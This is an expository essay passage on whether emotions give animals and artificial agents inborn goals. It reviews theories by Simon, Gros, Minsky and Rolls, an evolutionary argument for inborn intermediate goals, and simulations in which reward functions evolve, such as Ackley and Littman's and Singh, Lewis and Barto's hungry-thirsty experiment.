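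In the park, the girl's goal is to reach the swings. The bark sets off the interrupt, and the goal of reaching her father replaces it. Once he has calmed her, she may go back to the swings or forget about them. If the dog kept barking, each bark could interrupt her escape too, and she might stand there screaming instead of reaching him. Simon uses such repeated interruption to explain why strong emotion can make behaviour worse.

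A week later, even seeing a quiet dog sets off the interrupt, because she has learned a new trigger. People can also learn new responses. One of Simon's examples is a trained soldier who responds to the sound of an approaching aircraft with an elaborate series of actions. As people become more skilled, they need fewer interruptions. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while an experienced cyclist can talk while riding. A child who grew up with dogs might likewise step aside from a barking one without losing track of her plan.

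Simon's theory supports the claim that emotions change which goal an animal pursues. It doesn't settle the question of innateness, since Simon says the response to an interruption may be genetically determined or learned. It also makes little distinction between emotions and drives, because hunger interrupts too once it passes a threshold. The interrupt may only switch between goals. Something else has to link the bark to the goal of reaching a parent, and that link could be one of Sloman's motive generators. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) later drew on both Simon and Sloman for a theory in which emotions accompany interruptions and conflicts among goals.

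### Emotions as weights on goals

The physicist Claudius Gros considers how an animal has to divide its time among many possible activities over longer periods. He thinks fear mainly directs thought to the danger and usually doesn't cause flight directly. *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences* (Gros, 2021) describes an artificial agent that can choose to play chess, play Go or join a chat. After each activity, the agent classifies the experience as satisfying, challenging or boring. A game might count as boring if the agent's estimated chance of winning never fell below 70 per cent. The agent can apply the same categories to an activity its designer never thought of.

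The agent also has a "character", a fixed set of proportions in which it is supposed to experience these states. It adjusts how often it chooses each activity until its actual experience is as close as possible to its character. Gros measures the mismatch with a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = sum of P × log(P / E)

P is the target share of a state, E is its actual share, and the sum runs over all the states. D is zero when all the actual shares match their targets.

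Here is a version for the girl, with invented numbers.

| | Calm | Excited | Frightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her character | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Afternoons with her father | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Afternoons among dogs, at first | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Afternoons among dogs, after several have barked at her | 0% | 20% | 80% |

At first she can match her character exactly by spending a quarter of her afternoons among dogs, because three-quarters of 80% gives the 60% of calm that she needs. Once several dogs have barked at her, no mixture is an exact match. The mixture with the smallest D now has her among dogs on about one afternoon in seven, so her fear has reduced her time with dogs but not ended it.

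Gros suggests that an agent could also correct short-term departures from its character, which has an odd consequence for fear. After ten calm afternoons in a row, the girl would be 10 percentage points short of her target for fright and would go looking for a dog. Some children enjoy being scared, but this girl hides behind her father when she is scared. The model works better for Gros's own examples, since someone who has been bored for a week will plausibly look for a challenge.

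Gros's agent starts with a character and a list of activities. An animal could be born with a character that gives weight to activities its genes don't specify, but that character only affects how the animal chooses among goals that are already available. Gros does not claim that the model matches particular processes in the brain, and he had not yet worked out a detailed test. He suggests giving people several tasks, letting them choose how often to do each, and comparing their choices with an earlier assessment of their character.

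Gros's earlier chapter in the *Handbook of Research on Synthetic Emotions and Sociable Robotics* (2009) had tied emotion to reward. In that account, an angry person tries to become less angry, and success produces a reward signal that strengthens whatever worked. Gros supposed that genes set a preferred level for each emotional process, and that departures from that level produce the signals the animal learns from. He called this a working hypothesis and said there was no direct clinical evidence for its overall validity. In both versions of his account, he held that reasoning can't choose an agent's most basic goals and that emotions must.

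### Praise and blame

Minsky was interested in how a child gets a goal that isn't just a step towards one she already has. In his main example, a girl, Carol, is making a pretend cake out of mud. She tries to fill a cup with a fork, fails, and succeeds with a spoon. Her disappointment and satisfaction teach her which tool to use. Then a stranger scolds her, and she is frightened, stops what she is doing and runs to her mother. She may learn from this to avoid that spot, but she probably stays interested in filling cups with mud.

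Her mother then scolds her for the mess. Carol feels ashamed and becomes less inclined to play with mud at all. If her mother had praised her, she would have felt proud and wanted to do it more. Minsky concludes that children learn how to reach their goals through trial and error, but learn which goals to have from the praise and blame of people they are attached to.

Suppose the girl in the park wants to pat a neighbour's dog and takes hold of its tail. The dog growls, so she changes her method and tries its back next time. But if her father tells her that bothering dogs is a nasty thing to do, his disapproval may change her goal, so that she no longer wants to pat them.

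Minsky thinks the effect depends on attachment because a stranger who could change a child's goals could get her to do anything. Children with some resistance to this would have been more likely to survive. He concedes that compliments from strangers also have some influence, and says attachment is only part of the explanation.

He knew of no brain research that had found the mechanism for this kind of learning. His indirect evidence comes from studies of separation, including the psychiatrist John Bowlby's conclusion that infant rhesus monkeys separated from their mothers for up to six days still showed effects two years later. These studies are good evidence that attachment matters for development, but they don't show that praise and blame act on goals.

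Pride and shame are also poor candidates for starting a child's learning. Minsky quotes the psychologist Michael Lewis, who says that these emotions require a sense of self, standards, and the ability to judge one's own behaviour by them. A child has to learn a great deal before she has these. Attachment comes earlier, and Bowlby argued that it doesn't depend on being fed, since infants become attached to people who have never met their bodily needs.

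### Whether every goal can be described as a reward

Any behaviour can be described as maximising a reward, so a defender of reward could say that Carol found her mother's praise rewarding, that the girl found it rewarding to be near her father, and that Sloman's agent finds it rewarding to get whatever is on its list. If we define a reward of 1 for doing exactly what an agent does in each situation and 0 for doing anything else, the agent maximises its reward whatever it does. A ball rolling downhill also maximises reward if the reward is for losing height.

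This description is always available, so it can't be evidence about how an agent works. Finding out whether an agent has a reward signal requires looking inside it for a quantity that varies with outcomes and changes what the agent does later. A ball contains no such quantity. Sloman's agent keeps track of whether it got what it wanted, but it doesn't use this to decide what to want next. Gros's agent is harder to classify, because it changes its behaviour to reduce a single number, D. This number functions much like a reward, although it rates a whole pattern of experience rather than a single event.

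*A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior* similarly argues that motivation in general is something people infer from regularities in behaviour and experience, and that psychologists should study the mental computations that produce those regularities.

A more serious objection is that the brain needs a common measure. According to *Elster's Eclecticism on Emotion* (2021), any behaviour must be able to compete with any other that might replace it, so the brain needs a mechanism for weighing them, and options compete on prospective reward. This is a claim about what happens in the brain, so it isn't enough to reply that anything can be described as reward.

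Sloman's group did allow for competition between goals. In *A proposal for a study of motive processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) hold that people have many independent motives, which don't all derive from one top-level goal. They propose motive generators, along with motive comparators that help select between motives. A comparator could follow a simple rule, such as escaping before playing, without predicting any reward. But simple rules are less plausible for finer choices. If the girl would walk past a quiet dog for a large ice cream but not for a small one, she seems to be weighing her fear against the ice cream on something like a common scale.

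Even then, the scale might not measure expected reward alone. In *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, the neuroscientist Peter Dayan writes that careful experiments on animals show that the standard view of motivation, as a prediction of total future reward, is incomplete. Motivation may therefore have other sources, but this doesn't establish that animals have goals that don't depend on reward.

### How an experiment could tell the designs apart

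In the 1930s and 1940s, psychologists argued about whether latent learning occurs, meaning whether animals learn things unrelated to their current goals. Simon reviewed the evidence and found two fairly consistent patterns. Animals learned only when they could see the results of their actions, but they didn't need any obvious reward or punishment. They learned without reward mainly when no strong, unrelated drive occupied them.

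Simon proposed that motivation decides what an animal attends to, and that the animal learns about whatever it attends to. A hungry rat looking for food in a maze can also learn where it gets an electric shock, because the shock interrupts the search. Simon predicted that a hungrier rat would be harder to interrupt and would learn less about the shock. He attributed the learning to the interruption, not to the shock being a punishment.

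These results support the last step in Sloman's design, in which the agent learns without reward, but they don't show where the agent's goals come from. A rat that gets no food may still get an internal reward for exploring, as theories of curiosity propose. It could also learn the layout of a maze without any reward and then rely on reward to decide where to go.

A better experiment would interfere with the reward signal itself. In an artificial agent, an engineer can easily delete the signal and see whether the agent still takes up new goals. In an animal, researchers could start with an event that produces a goal the first time it happens. Suppose a loud noise sends a young animal to its mother, even when it has to find a way round a barrier. The researchers would repeat the noise many times, and each time the animal reached its mother, they would block the brain signal they believe carries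 reward.

If the animal goes to its mother because it expects reward there, it should gradually stop going, even if the expectation was inborn. If a motive generator produces the goal, the animal should set off as readily on the twentieth trial as on the first, and also get faster at going round the barrier. The researchers would need a second group with the signal intact, since any animal may get used to a noise. They would also have to check that the blocking hadn't just made the animals sluggish.

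If only the animals with the blocked signal stopped going to their mothers, this would be strong evidence that the goal depended on reward. If they kept going, this would be weaker evidence for a motive generator, because the researchers might have blocked the wrong signal.

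## The evolutionary argument for inborn goals

Rolls thinks that inborn rewards give an animal its goals, and Sloman thinks that inborn mechanisms can produce goals without any reward. Either way, natural selection must have built something that favours some outcomes over others before the animal has learned anything. Several authors have given reasons to expect this. Put together, their reasons make an argument that starts from four premises:

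1. An animal meets too many situations to inherit a response to each one.
2. Fitness, meaning success in surviving and leaving offspring, comes too late and too rarely for an animal to learn from it.
3. An animal can learn good actions within its lifetime if something scores their results early.
4. Genes can specify what counts as a good result more cheaply than they can specify every action.

If these are true, selection should favour inborn intermediate goals, such as eating and keeping warm, that usually lead to survival and offspring. One more premise connects these goals to emotion:

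5. Emotions carry these goals.

### The designer's problem

In *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) defends the first premise by comparing evolution to a designer, while warning that evolution has no purposes. Page imagines someone who has to build an agent that can cope with its surroundings. The designer could write a library of instructions with the right response to every situation. This works when there are few situations, but in a rich environment two situations that look alike can differ in a detail that changes which action is best. Page compares an agent that relies on such a library to the background characters in old video games, who get stuck in loops when something happens that the programmers didn't foresee.

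The agent therefore has to make its own decisions. The designer could give it only the ultimate goal, but an animal would then have to calculate how each possible action affects its reproductive success. Page thinks this would take far too long and is probably beyond any nervous system.

An animal also couldn't replace the calculation by learning from experience which actions lead to offspring. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains in Asterisk that it would be dead or failing to mate before it had learned anything from signals of survival and reproduction. He concludes that evolution built intermediate rewards instead. Food and warmth are obvious examples, but play and exploration are also rewarding, although the skills they teach only become useful later. The rewards may also differ between species, so that a young beaver likes picking up sticks and a young squirrel takes an interest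 in acorns.

An animal also has too few offspring to learn from. Suppose a bird breeds once a year, and eating a certain berry raises its chance of rearing a chick from 50% to 60%. By the usual standards of statistics, the bird would need nearly 400 breeding seasons on each diet to detect the difference. If the berry is sweet and the bird was born liking sweetness, it can learn to choose the berry after one mouthful.

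In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, the economist Arthur Robson (2001) studied how a fixed scale of good and bad results helps an individual learn. He used a standard problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds. He found that individuals whose scale reflects expected offspring can adapt quickly to any set of odds by using a simple rule of thumb, without needing any beliefs about probabilities.

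### Why a taste can be better than knowledge

The evolutionary argument explains why an animal needs early signs of success. It is less obvious that the animal has to want intermediate things, such as food, for their own sake. Someone who knew that food keeps people alive could eat for that reason, without enjoying it.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that an animal with a perfect understanding of the world would in fact do best if it cared only about its descendants. Tastes for other things become useful when its understanding is flawed. In their model, an animal decides whether to accept an option, such as eating some food, and it succeeds if it survives long enough to reproduce. Its chance of success is p if it eats and q if it doesn't, and it has to estimate both. It eats if

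y + (estimate of p) − (estimate of q) > 0

Success is worth 1 to the animal, and y is how much it enjoys eating, apart from any consequences. If its estimates are accurate, the best value of y is 0.

In one example, p can be anything from 0 to 1 and the animal judges it perfectly. Its chance of success if it goes hungry, q, is always 1/3, but the animal doesn't know this and estimates q as a random number between 0 and 1. Without a taste for food, it chooses whichever option looks better and succeeds 50% of the time. The best taste is y = 1/3, which raises its success rate to about 52.5%. If it knew the true value of q, it would succeed 55.6% of the time, so the taste makes up a little under half of the difference.

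The best taste for a thing therefore depends on the mistakes an animal makes as well as on how valuable the thing is. For example, an animal that likes sex and knows what leads to it doesn't also need to like courtship.

Selection could have improved the animal's knowledge instead, but Samuelson and Swinkels think this is much harder, which supports the fourth premise. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, selection can favour whichever degree of liking works best, however complicated the reason. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take far more trial and error. People's behaviour today also suggests that they have intermediate goals. They use contraception, and many overeat, which would be strange if they were directly trying to leave descendants.

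The model explains why tastes are useful alongside imperfect knowledge, but not how they start learning, because the animal makes only one decision and already has estimates of the consequences. In most of the examples, the best taste is stronger when the animal's information is worse, although Samuelson and Swinkels also construct a case in which this pattern fails. If the pattern holds for newborns, they should have strong tastes, because their information is very poor.

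### What newborns can already do

Many animals do the right thing before they have had any chance to learn it. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, point out that spiders can build webs and whales can swim soon after birth. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles, which head out to sea. Even if a hatchling found the water rewarding, it might well be eaten on the beach if it had to try several directions first.

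These cases are a problem for the first premise at the age that matters most. An animal's first hours are probably the most predictable part of its life, even if over its whole life it may well meet too many situations to inherit a response to each one. Turtles hatch on a beach, and mammals are born beside a mother who has milk. Inherited responses work best in predictable conditions, so a newborn may need inborn goals less than it will a few months later. The third premise also needs a qualification, because an animal can learn only from mistakes it survives.

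In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. He thinks animals can learn so fast because they are born with highly structured connections between their neurons. The human genome can't list these connections one by one, because its roughly 3 billion letters can hold at most 6 billion bits of information and the brain has trillions of connections. Zador concludes that the genome must contain the wiring in a compressed form, a constraint he calls the "genomic bottleneck".

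The bottleneck supports part of the fourth premise, since genes that can't list every connection can't list every action either. But it also means that short genetic rules can produce much useful wiring. For example, a rule that each cell should connect to its nearest neighbours determines millions of connections. The fourth premise compares the genetic information needed to specify goals with the amount needed to specify every action separately. The realistic alternative is a compact set of rules that produces many actions, and it isn't obvious that goals need less information than those rules.

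Some goals are also hard for genes to specify. Genes can make sweetness rewarding by connecting one kind of taste receptor to the reward system, but no receptor detects good standing with others, which is why Sutskever found the desire for it so puzzling. The premise is most plausible for goals that an animal can recognise with a simple sensor.

Inherited goals depend on inherited wiring, such as a circuit that makes sweetness rewarding. The dispute is over how much of the inherited wiring evaluates results and how much produces behaviour directly. Marblestone cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate number of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He takes this as a sign that much of evolution's innovation occurred in the regions that supply inborn rewards. But he also says these regions control inborn reflexes,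 so we can't tell from a count of cell types whether the innovation was for rewards or reflexes.

### When a reflex is enough

Whether selection favours a reflex or a goal depends partly on how reliable the available cues are. The philosopher Kim Sterelny calls the simplest arrangement a detection system and gives the cockroach as an example. Hairs at its rear respond to gusts of air, and a gust makes it run. Predators cause enough of these gusts for the response to be worth having, so the cockroach doesn't need to represent safety as a goal.

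In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett builds on Sterelny's work to explain when an animal would benefit from preferences, by which he means states that rank the available actions according to the animal's condition and surroundings. A detection system, which responds to a simple cue, is good enough when that cue reliably indicates what matters. It does badly when the same cue can indicate different things, or when other organisms produce misleading cues. For example, approaching lights worked well enough for moths until people invented candles.

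Preferences also help when actions compete for the same parts of the body. Spurrett imagines an animal built like a Swiss Army knife, with a separate appendage for each activity. It could drink and scratch itself at the same time, but it would be huge and carry many parts it rarely used. Real animals use the same limbs for several purposes, so a dog can't walk and scratch at once. Spurrett argues that ranking the options by value settles such conflicts more efficiently than a fixed order of priority, because the benefits and drawbacks of each action keep changing.

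Such comparisons need a common scale. Rolls adds in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* that different rewards must have similar ranges, so that each is sometimes chosen. If food were always more rewarding than water, the animal would die of thirst.

Sometimes a mechanism much cruder than a goal can produce useful behavior. Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but they don't eat their own eggs while laying them. Spurrett explains that a hormone stops their mouths from moving while they lay. The slug protects its offspring without a goal of protecting them, or even a preference that overrides eating. Researchers therefore can't infer an inborn goal just because an animal reliably does something useful.

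Spurrett also argues that preferences could have evolved before anything like beliefs. He points out that some reinforcement learning programs learn which action is best in each situation without any model of how the world works. This makes it more plausible that an animal could evaluate things before it knew much about them. He qualifies the comparison because programmers often give such a program a ready-made description of its situation. A program that learns chess usually doesn't have to work out from an image which piece is a bishop. He calls his conclusion a "how possibly" scenario, an account of how evolution could have gone.

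An inborn ranking of actions would also be useful to an animal that never learned anything. So even if newborns have inborn preferences, selection may have favoured those preferences because they improved decisions, and their role in learning may have come later.

### From inborn goals to emotions

The first four premises support any kind of inborn evaluation, and hunger fits them at least as well as fear does. Hunger makes food rewarding long before an animal could learn that food keeps it alive, and leaves the animal free to find it in whatever way works. If hunger is a drive rather than an emotion, the argument so far gives no reason to think emotions are involved.

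Creatures that presumably have no emotions can still have goals in a broad sense. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, give the example of a simple bacterium, which has to control its temperature and acidity, among other things. They think such goals are often limits to stay within rather than quantities to maximise. An animal might need to gather food while keeping its risk below a certain level, and they argue that maximising a single reward can't always represent such a goal. Theories that derive reward from bodily needs still depend on evolution to explain where the limits came from.

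Rolls connects inborn goals to emotions by defining emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce. He also argues that this arrangement is efficient, because genes have to specify only one set of rewards for both motivation and emotion. For example, hunger makes the taste of food more rewarding, and the same reward that motivates the animal to eat produces an emotion when the food arrives. This explains why emotions would accompany inborn goals, but the goals still come from the rewards.

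In *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions*, the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides (2008) describe the mind as a collection of specialised programs for tasks such as finding food, recognising faces and sleeping. Programs that work well separately can interfere with each other. For example, it would be disastrous to fall asleep while a lion was approaching. Tooby and Cosmides propose that emotions are higher-level programs that evolved to coordinate the others. Sznycer (2017), in *Adaptationism carves emotions at their functional joints*, defends the same view and adds that a program that solves one problem well can be useless or even harmful when it is activated by a different problem.

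Tooby and Cosmides's main example is the fear of being stalked. A woman walking alone at night hears a rustle in the bushes. She notices faint sounds she would normally ignore, and she needs less evidence than usual to conclude that something is there. Safety becomes her main goal, and she stops feeling hungry. She looks for places to hide, and a closet or the branches of a tree may now seem safe. Her fear also activates specialised learning, so an actual attack could change how she reacts for the rest of her life.

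According to the evolutionary argument, selection shaped each emotional program to fit a situation that recurred over many generations, and to produce the response that worked best on average. If there is a 2% chance of a leopard in a tree, walking around the tree usually makes sense because the detour takes little effort. Children can therefore become careful in the dark without first surviving an ambush.

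On this theory, emotions can supply goals as well as rearrange them. Tooby and Cosmides suggest, for example, that vindictiveness creates the goal of injuring the person who caused offence. But coordination is useful only if there are already several programs that could conflict, and a newborn that can do little except suck, cry and sleep has less to coordinate. The theory therefore gives a good reason to think that emotions guide learning throughout life, but a weaker reason to think that learning begins with them.

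Tooby and Cosmides also see no principled reason to separate strong drives from emotions, and propose treating hunger as an emotion program. That would remove the objection about hunger, but almost any inborn motivation would then support the fifth premise, as it would under Rolls's broad definition of emotion.

### Whether the argument is testable

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists "Untestability and Story Telling" among the objections to the field. Critics worry that people can invent an evolutionary explanation for almost anything. For example, if babies feared dogs from birth, someone could say it was because wolves killed their ancestors, and if they didn't, that it was because dogs helped their ancestors hunt.

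A trait can also exist without selection having favoured it. Hamidi and Deacon point out that chance changes in gene frequencies and periods of relaxed selection also shape organisms. Even if all five premises were true, they would show only that inborn emotional goals would have been useful, and animals lack many traits that would be useful.

Tooby and Cosmides accept that some traits are by-products of selection or random noise, but they think researchers can identify adaptations by checking how closely the details of a trait match the problem it is supposed to solve. For example, they propose that guilt corrects a person who has given too little weight to someone else's welfare. If so, people should feel guiltier about harm they caused by accident than about harm they foresaw and accepted, because only the accident gives them new information. This prediction is surprising because people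 usually blame others less for accidents, but studies have found the pattern. However, one of these studies dates from 1987, three years before the paper that Tooby and Cosmides cite for their theory, so the theory may have explained a known result rather than predicted a new one.

They also predicted that physically stronger people would get angry more easily, because their ancestors could more often get their way by threatening others. They report that studies have supported this. But a strong child could learn through ordinary rewards that anger works, and would then show the same pattern in adulthood. Neither result shows that a newborn has the emotion or needs it to learn.

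Samuelson and Swinkels offer an idea about fear that researchers could test more directly. Suppose each crossing of a snake-filled swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and otherwise has no noticeable effect. Eating a poisonous mushroom kills 2 people in 1,000 and makes the rest very ill. One mushroom is more dangerous than one crossing, but people who get ill stop eating the mushrooms, while people who cross safely have no reason to stop. Over 1,000 crossings, the chance of a fatal bite is about 63%. Selection should therefore produce inborn fear of dangers that kill without warning, even if other dangers are deadlier on a single exposure.

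Samuelson and Swinkels were explaining a pattern that was already well known, that many people fear snakes and few fear mushrooms. For a fair test, researchers would first rank a long list of ancestral dangers by how much warning each one gives and by how many people it killed, then measure which ones frighten inexperienced infants. If the infants' fears matched the number of deaths and not the lack of warning, that would be evidence against the explanation.

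The fourth premise needs a test on animals that have had almost no experience. Researchers could try Rolls's test of an arbitrary action on a newly hatched chick by letting it step on a coloured tile to turn on a heater. If the chick learned to do this, and switched to another tile when the heater's controls changed, that would be good evidence for an inborn evaluation of warmth, though not for an inborn emotion. To support the fifth premise, researchers would have to find something that young animals normally learn, but fail to learn when fear, affection or another emotion is impaired and their hunger and other drives work normally.

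Such experiments can show what animals inherit today, but not which conditions caused it to evolve. Programmers can study those conditions by letting reward signals evolve in simulated animals and observing when selection favours intermediate goals.

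## Simulations in which the reward signal evolves

In 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a world of agents that inherited their goals and had to learn how to reach them. Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* describes the world as a grid containing food, predators and hiding places. At each time step, an agent moved to one of the four neighbouring squares. It had to eat to keep its energy up and could reproduce once it had stored enough. Agents that found food and avoided predators lived longer and left more offspring, without any scoring by Ackley and Littman.

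### Agents that inherit an evaluation

Each agent had two small neural networks. The evaluation network rated the agent's situation with a single number, based on what the agent could see and how much energy it had. The agent's genes fixed this network for life. The action network chose the agent's next move. The genes set only the starting state of this network, and the agent changed it by learning.

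After each move, the agent compared its new evaluation with the previous one. Suppose its genes set the evaluation at 0.4 two squares from a plant and 0.6 one square away. A step towards the plant would produce a signal of +0.2 and make the agent more likely to repeat that move. An agent that inherited the opposite evaluations would starve because it would learn to avoid food.

The reward signal in these simulations came from inside the agent. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, recommends thinking of animals the same way, since an animal's reward signals come from its own nervous system.

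Ackley and Littman compared this design with four others. In the first, agents learned but never reproduced, so nothing could evolve. In the second, they reproduced with mutations but couldn't learn. In the third, they did neither and kept their initial random networks. In the fourth, they ignored their surroundings and moved at random. Ackley and Littman ran 100 populations of each kind until each died out or reached a million time steps.

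The populations that both evolved and learned did best, and those that only learned were close behind. About 60% of the populations that only evolved were extinct by step 1,500. This was hardly better than the result for populations with fixed random networks, and both groups did worse than agents that moved at random.

Ackley and Littman suggested that it is "easier to generate a good evaluation function than a good action function". This is close to the fourth premise of the evolutionary argument, that genes need less information to specify good results than good actions. The difference was modest in their agents, whose genome specified 28 connection strengths for the evaluation network and 56 for the action network.

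The name "learning only" is misleading, because those agents also had inborn evaluation networks, though random ones. In a large enough group, a few agents would happen to rate food highly and predators poorly, and a population counted as alive until its last member died, so those few could keep it alive. The experiment therefore shows that inborn evaluation combined with learning can beat inborn behaviour, even before selection has improved the evaluation. It can't show that learners need an inborn evaluation, because Ackley and Littman gave their agents no other signal to learn from.

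Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, say the original report gave no learning rates, code or statistical tests. They rebuilt the world on a 100 × 100 grid and ran 4,000 populations of each kind, stopping each run after 2,000 steps.

| Population | Mean survival (steps) | Median survival (steps) | Still alive at step 2,000 |
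|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 888 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 844 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 799 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 766 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 748 | 2.3% |

The order is nearly the same as in 1991, although fixed networks did slightly better than random movement this time. The gap of about 60 steps between the top two rows is too large to be due to chance. But 2,000 steps is a short time for evolution, so these figures probably understate its effect.

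Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also tested agents that used a short list of adjustable rules in place of each neural network. Rule-based populations that learned but did not evolve survived for 1,149 steps on average, longer than neural-network populations that did both. Changing the type of learner improved survival more than adding evolution did, so the benefit of an inborn evaluation may depend heavily on the type of learner that inherits it.

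### How inherited goals gave way to inherited behaviour

Ackley and Littman let one long-lived population continue for millions of steps and measured how quickly different genes changed. Mutations occurred equally often in all genes, so if a gene hardly changed over many generations, this was probably because agents with mutations in it died or failed to reproduce.

Ackley and Littman compared genes for evaluating food, genes for acting towards food, and genes that had no function. The evaluation genes changed the least during the first 600,000 steps, and the action genes changed the least after that. Their explanation was that early agents had to learn to approach food, so an agent that didn't value food was at a serious disadvantage. Later agents approached food from birth, so it mattered less whether they valued it.

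This is an example of the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist J. M. Baldwin proposed in 1896. Animals that can learn a useful behaviour survive, so their family line continues until a mutation makes the behaviour inborn. The parents don't pass on what they learned.

Hinton and Nowlan had shown in 1987 how large the effect can be, using a much simpler model that Mitchell also describes. Their agents had 20 connections, and only one of the roughly one million possible settings was useful. Genes could fix a connection or leave it open, and each agent had 1,000 tries at guessing the open ones. Without learning, the population never improved. With learning, agents that had inherited some correct connections could guess the rest, and those that succeeded sooner left more offspring. But many connections stayed open, about 30% after 500 generations in a later replication, because an agent that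 can learn something quickly gains little from being born with it.

An inborn goal can be a temporary stage in evolution. If the best action stays the same for long enough, selection may make the action itself inborn, as it seems to have done for newly hatched turtles that head for the sea. Inborn goals should last longer where the best action varies from place to place. Once the inborn behaviour is good enough, it protects a poor evaluation from selection, an effect Ackley and Littman called shielding. An animal could therefore have inborn likes and dislikes that no longer serve the purpose they evolved for.

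These results all come from one run and from genes related to food. In *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, Mitchell and Forrest (1993) cautioned that the effect had not been fully analysed and that its strength was unknown.

### The optimal reward problem

Ackley and Littman's simulation shows that an evaluation can evolve, but leaves open which evaluation would be best. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) turned that question into a well-defined problem. Ackley and Littman's agents inherited something like a value function. In the formula for prediction error, r + γV(next) − V(now), their genes set V, while r was always 0 and γ was 1. Singh and colleagues' agents instead inherit the reward, r, and have to learn the value function, V.

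The problem is to find the reward function whose learner achieves the highest average fitness:

r* = argmax over r in R of E[F(h(A, r, e))], with e drawn from P

"Argmax" means the r that makes the expression after it as large as possible. Singh and colleagues' first experiment, in which an agent gets hungry and thirsty, helps explain the other symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the hungry-thirsty experiment |
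|---|---|---|
| A | The learner, with its learning rule and its limitations | A program that learns by trial and error |
| R | The set of candidate reward functions | 3,240 ways of scoring hunger and thirst |
| r | One candidate from R | For example, 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 when it is |
| P | How likely each environment is | Food and water are in two randomly chosen corners |
| e | One environment drawn from P | Food in the north-east corner, water in the south-east |
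| h | Everything that happens to A when it lives in e and learns from r | A life of 75,000 time steps |
| F | The fitness of such a life | The number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry |
| E | The average over environments and chance events | The mean over many simulated lives |
| r* | The best reward function in R | See the next table |

The simulations involve two searches. One is for a single reward function that works well across all the environments, as evolution might find over many generations. The other is each agent's search for good behaviour in the one environment where it lives. The reward function can reflect the fact that water is always useful, but each agent has to learn where the water is.

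### The hungry-thirsty experiment

The agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with internal barriers. If it eats at the food corner, it stops being hungry for one step. If it drinks at the water corner, it stops being thirsty, and at each later step there is a 10% chance that thirst returns. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat.

Neighbouring corners are at least five moves apart, and the agent has a 0.9⁵ (about 59%) chance of going five steps without becoming thirsty. It therefore has to keep going back and forth, and some of its trips to the food will fail.

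The obvious reward is fitness itself. Singh and colleagues tested the simple version, a positive score when the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise, as well as versions with any two values for those conditions. They also tested rewards that took account of thirst. For each candidate, they tried several learning rates and amounts of random exploration and used the best result, so no candidate lost because its settings were unsuitable. The winner was a reward that differed from fitness:

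| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

With fitness as its reward, an agent gets no reward the first time it drinks. To learn that drinking is good, it has to reach the food before thirst returns, eat, and repeat the trip until the value of eating spreads back along the path to the water. With the best reward, a hungry agent gets 0.04 more reward on each step when it isn't thirsty than when it is, so it starts to learn that drinking is good as soon as it has drunk.

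A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps on average, so this difference makes it worth roughly 0.4, a little less than a meal. If the difference were ten times larger, a drink would be worth about 4, and the agent would have good reason to stay near the water. Singh and colleagues found rewards that kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but those agents ate too rarely. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and fitness was highest at a penalty of 0.04.

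The small negative scores for hunger probably helped in another way. The agent began with expectations close to 0 for every action. When each hungry step scores below 0, the actions it has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, so it keeps exploring. Singh and colleagues suspect that the simplest fitness-based reward did so badly because it had no negative values.

Not every number in the table has a purpose. The best reward oddly scores a fed agent higher when it is thirsty than when it is not, but agents were rarely in either fed state, and Singh and colleagues left both states out when they calculated the thirst penalty.

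In a second experiment, food was inside two boxes, and an agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent slightly less than usual when a box was half-open, so the agent learned to open boxes while they were still empty. To an observer, this would look like play. When food appeared, the agent could take advantage of it immediately, while an agent with a fitness-based reward had to start learning then.

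Both experiments support the idea that inborn intermediate goals help a learner. Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that no sharp line separates a reward for eating from a reward for exploring, and that the two differ in how directly they lead to evolutionary success. But neither experiment required an emotion. A penalty for thirst is a drive, and a reward for opening boxes looks more like curiosity than fear or affection.

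### Evolved rewards and emotional appraisals

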